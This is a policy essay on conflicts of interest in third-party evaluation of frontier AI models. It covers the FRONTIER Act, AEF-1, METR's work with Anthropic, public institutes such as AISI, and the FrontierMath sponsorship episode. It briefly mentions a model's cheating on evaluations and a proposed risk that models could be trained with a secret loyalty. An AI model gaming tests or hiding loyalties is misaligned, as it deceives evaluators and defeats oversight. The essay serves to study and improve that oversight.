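The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would add the missing licence. Its sponsors drew it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill includes a yearly compliance audit with almost the same independence wording as Illinois. For the biggest developers, those that over three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, it adds an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

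According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, the auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, and the verifier judges whether following it would reduce catastrophic risk enough. Under the bill, the reduction is enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest experts could estimate those benefits and risks very differently, so a verifier has a lot of room to please a client.

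The bill tries to counter this in several ways:

- To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. The department would write the detailed conflict rules within 180 days.
- The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer cannot soften it first, and officials can ask for the unredacted evidence.
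- The department can order another assessment to reproduce a finding, which amounts to a backcheck.
- A verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

The last rule gives verifiers a reason to list every weakness they find, but the developer still chooses among the licensed bodies and may prefer one that lists fewer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". But rating agencies competed too, and Moody's looked for "middle ground" with Merrill Lynch. Competition would improve verification only if verifiers feared losing their licences more than losing customers. Catastrophes are rare, so the department would mostly have to find bad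 work by rereading it.

The bill also removes one reason for verifiers to be careful, by limiting lawsuits against them. People could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports some legal protection, because auditors have far less money than developers and might otherwise refuse the riskiest jobs. But the paper would protect only auditors who follow best practice, and it warns against leaving nobody liable.

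Six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it passed, it would probably displace the Illinois audit, because the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the state laws that the Act's preemption clause targets.

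California considered a similar scheme in 2025. SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers and would have given certified developers some protection in court, but it did not pass that year.

### Too few qualified firms

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that a few hundred people worldwide specialize in outside safety evaluation. It estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If a law requires more audits than these people can do well, some audits may be rushed.

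Supporters reply that demand will create supply. Large professional firms could hire the specialists as subcontractors, and academics could train for part-time audit work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start in Illinois gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. The FRONTIER Act's requirement would not take effect until a year after the department had licensed a verifier able to take on a client.

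These replies are fairly convincing for compliance audits, which resemble work that large firms already do. They are weaker on enforcement, because regulators hesitate to close a firm when its clients have no alternative. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. In 2005, American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, for $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three firms. If only three bodies could verify a frontier developer, a threat to cancel a licence might be just as hard to believe.

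### Consultancies that sell the developers' products

The firms best placed to expand quickly often have other business with developers. Anthropic, for example, has hired Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, Accenture announced a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If a harsh evaluation drove customers away from Claude, Accenture could lose consulting work worth more than the evaluation fee.

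American accounting rules treat business ties between an auditor and its client as a conflict even when the client pays the auditor nothing for them. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking new listed audit clients for six months because it had run a business installing software made by PeopleSoft, a company it audited. A similar rule for AI could keep a consultancy from evaluating any developer whose models it resells or installs. The rule would be good, but it would reduce the supply of evaluators just when the law was increasing demand for them. A regulator would have to choose between starting more slowly and exempting the largest firms.

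### Capture of the overseer

An inspector can also grow too close to the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Senior people then had colleagues recheck the working papers for some of those audits. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspection deters a firm much less if it knows which files the inspectors will open.

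Sarbanes-Oxley guards against capture by allowing only two accountants on the five-member board and drawing most of the board's money from a levy on listed companies, not from the audit firms. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body with varied funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could take it over. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could win work from compulsory audits. The outside seats would therefore have to go to people who don't stand to gain such work.

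The FRONTIER Act offers less protection. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary who grants licences, and the Commerce Department also promotes American business. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry, but the bill does not require them to check whether the department was independent too.

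## The case for disclosure, editorial control and several evaluators

Some people in the field favour safeguards that evaluators and developers can adopt without waiting for a law. Evaluators would disclose their ties, keep control of their reports and work alongside other evaluators who might contradict them. Supporters do not want to wait because Illinois will not require audits until 2028, Congress may never pass the FRONTIER Act, and evaluators are already testing models. Between September and November 2026 alone, METR published summaries of its tests of three Anthropic models.

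These measures leave most ties in place, so they work mainly by raising p, the chance that someone catches the shading. Disclosing methods also helps with choices that no conflict rule could govern, such as how METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating or how large a computing budget an evaluator sets. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), performance in simulated hacking exercises rose by up to 59% when Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). A reader who knows the scoring rule and the budget can judge how much of the result depends on them.

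### Scarce expertise

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned by working at or with a developer, so a broad ban on such ties would remove much of the expertise that evaluations need. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials defend these ties by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body through which large developers share safety practices, reported that few outside organisations could assess models rigorously and securely.

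A broader ban leaves fewer qualified evaluators. Suppose 300 people can test a frontier model well, and 180 of them have worked for one of four developers in the past four years, 45 for each. A ban on anyone with a recent tie to any developer would leave 120 people. A rule that only stopped people from testing their former employer's models would leave 255 for each developer. But it would also let a former OpenAI employee who still held OpenAI shares test Anthropic's models.

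The argument suits the companies, which get evaluators they already know, but it is hard to dismiss while only a few hundred people do this work.

### What AEF-1 requires

On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a standard that evaluators largely wrote for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff contributed to the text, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the standard with Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as first author.

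Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer that owned the evaluator would fail this condition. An ordinary fee probably would not count as financial control, though a fee that supplied most of an evaluator's income might.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". According to Bak-Coleman, section 2.4(3) calls for disclosure of a stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. Section 2.4(5) covers staff on the evaluation who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The checklist repeats this employment question in a form the evaluator can answer with a yes or a no.

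Section 2.4 requires an evaluator to declare a conflict of interest but not to remove it. A tester who owned shares in the developer could comply by declaring them, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar a lead auditor from owning any.

### The Forum's letter

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for evaluators to work inside developers, the Forum published a letter setting out what would make such work credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

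1. Evaluators have full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate their conflicts. Frontier AI companies may not own or govern them or have "other significant commercial business" with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
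4. The company may not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and the funding has to be secure enough for evaluators to be confident of surviving them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms but goes further on business ties. Under its terms, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would seem to disqualify Accenture as an embedded evaluator for Anthropic. The letter would allow a flat fee. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose chief executive signed the letter, charges developers for its services to avoid subsidising private companies, according to *We are committed to transparency*. METR sees a fee as a threat to its independence, but FAR.AI has a point that free testing also benefits the company financially.

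Giving METR full editorial control would change how it works with Anthropic. METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same terms as its tests of Opus 5.5, which let Anthropic edit the draft. METR could refuse an edit, but Anthropic could still influence the wording before anyone else read it.

Redaction had a larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss shows readers where the gaps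 are, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

The letter might not have prevented this. Research secrets that would help a rival count as intellectual property, so a developer could follow the third condition and still withhold most of the evidence. Evaluators can do better when a developer redacts less. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

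Using several evaluators could help even if each is fallible. Suppose there is a 30% chance that any one evaluator would slant a particular finding in the developer's favor. If three evaluators work separately and their reasons for slanting it are unrelated, the chance that all three do so is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. This only works if all three can publish. If the developer sees the reports first and releases only the one it likes best, a practice called rating shopping, there is a 66% chance that it will have at least one slanted report to choose from.

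### What developers mean by independence

Developers' documents cover evaluation methods in more detail than evaluators' ties to developers. A Frontier Model Forum report lists "independence of judgment" among the traits of an effective assessment. It describes three jobs for outsiders: confirming a developer's work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplementing its staff. An expert who designs a biology test because the developer has too few biologists is supplementing its staff. That may produce a better test, but the expert is working much like a contractor, and outsiders would learn little about whether to trust the developer. The forum says the report describes practices its members use or are considering, and that their approaches differ.

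In its playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state which claim they test, which system and safeguards were tested, how much computing was allowed, and how evaluators looked for cheating or leaked answers. These details would make slanted results easier to spot. But the playbook has no rules on payment, share ownership, past employment or job offers, and it allows details to be withheld for security or confidentiality. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This request is technically reasonable because a model may do worse with unfamiliar tools, but it gives the tested company some say in the test.

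Anthropic has put more emphasis on access. In a September 2026 essay quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". He named METR as an example and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic also says it prefers pooled or government funding, a preference OpenAI's playbook doesn't state.

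### Bak-Coleman's objections

On December 3, 2026, Bak-Coleman criticised AEF-1 for what its questions leave out. He is right that the employment question covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left a developer last month, finished consulting for one last week or has a job offer from one can truthfully answer no. The general duty in section 2.4 covers all three as potential conflicts, but it relies on the evaluator to recognise the conflict and disclose it unprompted.

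Bak-Coleman's first example comes from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have made the talks public even though the employment question did not require it. The general duty to disclose apparently worked in this case, but it did not stop the evaluator from taking part, which would worry people more than the checklist's lack of a question about job talks.

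Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman found no mention of this in the report's AEF-1 checklist. METR had disclosed his background in its progress report for September to November 2025, which introduced him as "most recently a data scientist at OpenAI", but readers of the risk assessment shouldn't have to search old progress reports to find that out.

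The third example is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Bak-Coleman cites Hewitt's own website for the consulting, so this tie was public too.

Medical and scientific journals set a look-back period for past ties. PNAS, the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors goes back 36 months. Either period would have covered Cunningham's job and Hewitt's consulting.

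A 48-month lookback from December 2026 would reach December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would cover almost everyone who has worked on today's leading models. Banning people with ties from that period would exclude nearly all of these experts, while asking them to disclose their ties would exclude nobody. The shortage of experts is a reason to let people with past ties do evaluations, but it doesn't justify leaving those ties undisclosed. The Forum could add past jobs, consulting and pending offers to its checklist with little extra work.

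The next objection is that Section 2.2 bars control only by the tested company, so OpenAI could in principle control a group that evaluates Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the work. Bak-Coleman says the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's letter addresses more of this problem because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, but it doesn't specify whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

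The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing drug or device join the discussion of a medical guideline, but not vote on the affected recommendations. This is stricter than disclosure alone but less strict than exclusion. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a job offer from the developer could help run the tests while colleagues without such ties decide what the results mean.

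Bak-Coleman also objects to how AEF-1 treats relatives and donors. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, and whose funding comes from a charity that belongs to an early investor in the developer. He argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal either tie. The general duty to disclose should cover the sister's shares, because her brother knows about them. It is less useful for donors, because evaluators can disclose only the donor investments they know about. The Forum could require large donors to declare their stakes in AI companies before accepting their money.

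His remaining complaint is that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Disclosure would do little, because every evaluator has the same hope. The letter's ban on retaliation addresses that incentive more directly. Adan and colleagues treat independence as a property of the whole arrangement, not just of the evaluator, and suggest written, multi-year access terms. These would make it harder for a developer to punish an unfavorable report by shutting out its author.

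### Marriages, friendships and a shared office

In September 2026, Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. Curi's report contains no evidence that the marriage affected the findings. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies.

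METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges, who quotes the statement, praises METR's candour but argues that the statement understates the problem. He writes that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that under such a rule METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic.

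That conclusion is stronger than the evidence he quotes, because a statement about "some" staff doesn't show who worked on which evaluation. METR could answer most of the criticism by naming the companies concerned and keeping those staff off the relevant assessments. Readers can do little with a general statement about friendships, and experiments on disclosure cast doubt on how well people adjust even when a disclosure is specific.

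Close social ties also make it less useful to have several evaluators. The chance that all three would shade a finding is 2.7% only if their reasons are unrelated. If all three groups have the same friends at the developer and would shade the finding for their sake, the chance could be as high as 30%, the same as with one evaluator. To avoid this, a developer would need to choose groups from different social circles, with different funders. That is difficult because very few people can do the work, which is also why broad exclusions are difficult.

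## The case for a public body with legal independence

A tax-funded institute can test AI models without taking fees from developers or gifts from people who own shares in them. But it depends on the government, which may want a particular result as badly as any company does. National statistical offices have worked under this pressure for decades. Britain's inflation rate, for example, helps set the yearly rise in the state pension, which the government has to pay. Under statistical laws, the government can still fund the statisticians but loses many of its ways of influencing their figures.

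The case for copying this arrangement is strongest when results decide who gets paid or whether a company has broken the law, because whoever loses has a reason to attack the evaluator. A developer's rivals can dismiss a verdict from a firm the developer paid, and the developer can dismiss one from a charity whose donors fear AI. Both would find it harder to dismiss a verdict from an office that neither of them funds and that published its rules before the test.

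Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper of what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), says that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. AISI has since found serious problems that developers missed. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI released the model only after they were fixed.

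### How statistical offices keep ministers at a distance

In 2014 the UN General Assembly endorsed ten non-binding Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, under which citizens are entitled to official figures and statisticians should choose their methods on professional grounds. In Britain, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 moved the Office for National Statistics from the control of Treasury ministers to the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament. American statistical agencies are still part of government departments. For their independence, they rely on directives from the White House budget office and on a 2024 rule from the same office requiring those departments not to interfere in the agencies' work.

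The first safeguard protects the person in charge, since the head of an office who can easily be dismissed by a minister may produce favourable figures without being asked. The British monarch appoints the authority's chair and the National Statistician on the government's advice, and a committee of MPs questions the proposed chair beforehand. Protection is weaker in the United States, where the president can remove the director of the Census Bureau but must give Congress his reasons 60 days in advance. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics lacks even that protection, and President Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report.

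Control over methods matters because whoever chooses the scoring rule can often choose the result. METR's estimates for the same model, for example, were 11 and 270 hours under different scoring rules. Under the 2024 American rule, the statistical agency, rather than the department above it, decides how to collect and analyse its data. The British act also generally leaves methods to the authority, but it required the Chancellor's consent for certain changes to the Retail Prices Index, an old inflation index, because some government bonds pay out according to it.

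A release calendar stops ministers from burying bad news. Under the 2018 edition of Britain's statistical code, offices had to announce the exact date of a release at least four weeks ahead where practicable, and American agencies publish yearly schedules. Suppose an AI institute tests ten models and finds serious problems in four. If ministers hold back three of the four bad reports, the public sees one bad result in seven (14%) instead of four in ten (40%). Checking the published reports would reveal no error, because each one is accurate. If the release dates had been announced in advance, the public could see that three reports were missing.

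Statistical offices also keep their releases separate from political comment, so that ministers aren't the first to explain a figure. The British code requires ministers to issue their statements separately. A 1985 American directive required officials outside the statistical agency to wait an hour after release before commenting on major economic figures. Britain's act left a gap by letting ministers write the rules on pre-release access. In 2008 they allowed themselves and their officials to see figures up to 24 hours before publication.

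Confidentiality encourages people to answer honestly. Disclosing information that identifies a person or company can lead to up to two years in prison under the British act and up to five under American law. A similar rule for AI evaluators would weaken a developer's case for keeping its secrets from them, but it couldn't cover the evaluator's verdict. Statistical offices mostly publish totals in which no company is recognisable, whereas an AI evaluator has to publish a verdict on a named company. The law would have to protect the developer's research but not its reputation, and the developer would have far more reason to lobby ministers about its verdict than a shop does about the inflation rate.

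A public institute that evaluates AI also needs someone to check its work. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation does this for official statistics. It compares them with the Code of Practice for Statistics and can withdraw the badge that shows they comply. It is only partly independent, because it reports to the same authority that runs the statistical office. A similar body for AI evaluation could rerun some of the institute's tests and publish its own assessment of the methods.

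### Where the AI institutes stand

Neither the British nor the American AI institute has legal protections like these. The American institute, called CAISI until recently, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

| | UK Statistics Authority | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Parliament | Government decision | Government decision |
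| Appointing the head | The monarch, on ministers' advice | The government | The Commerce Department |
| Removing the head | Rules in the act | No special legal protection | No special legal protection |
| Publication | Advance dates under a code | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| Access | Can require companies to supply data | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Because AISI has no act of its own, ministers can change its purpose without asking Parliament. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, announced at a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, and wrote to the chair of a Commons committee about it ten days later. He said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications. The change may have been sensible, but a minister would need a new act to change the Statistics Authority's legal objective.

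AISI's staff have also worked closely with the politicians they serve. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. As adviser, she helped shape the government's approach to AI, including its work on economic growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Nothing suggests that this affected a test, but someone who helps make a policy has a reason to hope that the evidence supports it.

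No law sets out when ministers may see or discuss AISI's findings. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The next day he quoted the letter to MPs and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute posted the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website the same day. Burnham chose which passages MPs heard first, which the statistical code tries to prevent, although he released the letter quickly and it was advice rather than a test result.

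Parliament has also had trouble reaching the institute. The chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in September that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away, according to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*.

The American centre has had a worse year. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI models perform, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently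 been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of them there. The centre isn't a recognised statistical agency, so the 2024 rule's limits on this kind of interference don't apply to it.

A bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would establish the centre in law. It would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current maximum, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the centre would be independent only if the statute also protected its head, its methods and its right to publish.

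### Access without regulation

Statistical offices don't have to rely on goodwill for their data. A 2017 amendment to the British act lets the authority require companies to supply data for statistics, though the authority doesn't regulate their prices or products. AISI has no comparable power. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release. In autumn 2026, AISI lost access for 17 days at the White House's request, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

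British researchers disagree about how to fix this. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The statistical model would address much of both concerns, because AISI could have a legal right to test models while a different body decided what to do about the results. A British law might still be hard to enforce against an American company that refused testing, especially if the US government had told it to refuse.

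### Governments as buyers and promoters

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that outside evaluations, including those by governments, remove "real or perceived conflicts or biases". Critics reply that governments have conflicts of their own. They buy AI, use it in their own work and hope it will make their economies grow. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office and other bodies, including AISI, issued a press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, announcing both that the government would use frontier models in its cyber defences and that AISI was evaluating the latest ones. A month earlier, the AI minister had told Parliament that the government was determined to "seize that opportunity" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

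Some proposals would deepen the conflict. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers and to support government purchases from them. They cite an estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Their plan might well produce more evaluators, but an institute responsible for building up an industry would find it awkward to report that the industry's work was poor. Statistical offices avoid this problem by measuring industries without promoting them.

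Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing in the newsletter Policy Gradients, worry that someone could train an AI model to have a secret loyalty, meaning that it would favour a particular person or group whenever it could. Officials have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, but less reason to look for loyalty to the president they work for. They could also put pressure on developers. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, worth up to $200 million each, and the Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they need. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman don't show that any official has planted a secret loyalty, but their argument doesn't depend on this because it is about who would find one.

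Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a US government directive restricted foreign nationals' access to it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the company suspended access for all customers rather than try to determine which ones were allowed to use it. A developer over which officials have this much power might accept a biased government test without complaint.

One reply is to separate assessment from the final decision within government. Under an executive order from June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for models with advanced hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently before officials decide. These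 centres don't need developers' money and already have secure facilities. But they work for the Defense Department, so they would be better at catching the NSA's mistakes than at resisting the government as a whole.

Dillingham and colleagues would move the evaluator out of the executive branch. They want Congress to set up a technical team with legal authority to test the models that government offices use, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on science. Public auditors already have this kind of independence from the executive. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove them. The president can't dismiss the head of America's Government Accountability Office, who serves for fifteen years.

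Legislatures have interests too, and Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by defunding it. An American evaluator under Congress would also have limited powers, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. Such an evaluator could publish a verdict on a model, but it probably couldn't decide whether the developer may release the model.

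An independent institute might also have less money and influence. Some people told the Associated Press that moving the American centre closer to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The centre's budget is about an eighth of AISI's. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, credits its success partly to early political will, along with freedom to operate, money and talent. A Prime Minister may listen less to an institute he doesn't control. A legal duty on ministers to respond publicly to the institute's findings would help, as would a multi-year budget.

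Another reply is to use several public institutes, because governments don't all want the same result. The US government may want an American model to look good, while the French or South Korean government may not care. All three belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members already share methods, making it easier for one institute to check another's result. But in the joint exercises that Adan and colleagues studied, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Most of the leading developers are American, so a single request from the White House could also cut off all the foreign institutes' access to their models at once.

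## Have conflicts of interest bent AI benchmark results?

The proposals so far are all based on the idea that ties to developers change results, or would without safeguards. People who want to ban fees from developers think the danger is large, while many who would settle for disclosure think the ties often look worse than they are. Benchmarks are a good place to check this, because their results are numbers and others can often rerun the tests.

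Critics have found plenty of unfair advantages and arrangements that look bad, but much less proof of wrong scores. A developer that has seen a benchmark's questions has an unfair advantage over its rivals, but its score is wrong only if it used what it saw. Similarly, a benchmark with a secret sponsor looks bad even if every score on it is right.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and the best models of the time solved under 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%. The public did not learn until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

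In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known about the link to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, apart from an "unseen-by-OpenAI" held-out set.

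According to Epoch AI's fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch was still finalising that set a month after the o3 announcement.

Epoch did not name OpenAI as the sponsor earlier because its contract required OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so it does not explain why many of them were not told.

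OpenAI ran the test behind o3's 25% score on FrontierMath itself, and when it announced the score, nobody had checked the result on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI's side denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o3.

### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

On April 18, 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published its own measurement. The released model scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana. Several other things had changed since December, so this result alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had inflated its score.

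The released model was different from the one that scored 25%. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had a great deal of computing power for each problem. The results OpenAI published at the time also included a lower score.

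According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used better software around the model than Epoch did, and it probably ran an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

A second benchmark supports the innocent explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, itself tested both versions of o3. According to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December version scored 76%, or 88% without limits on computing. The released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that these were different models and that the December version had used more computing than customers would get.

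The parallel is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the first ARC-AGI dataset but had not directly trained the released version on it, which may explain some of the fall. Still, a customer who read "25%" in December and bought o3 in April got a weaker model than they had reason to expect, and this would have been true even if Epoch had taken no money from OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI's models do better on problems it could see?

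A better test compares scores on problems OpenAI could see with scores on problems it couldn't. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of even harder problems, and withheld 20 of the set's 48 private problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems between them, including five of the 20 withheld problems.

| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, held out |
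|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

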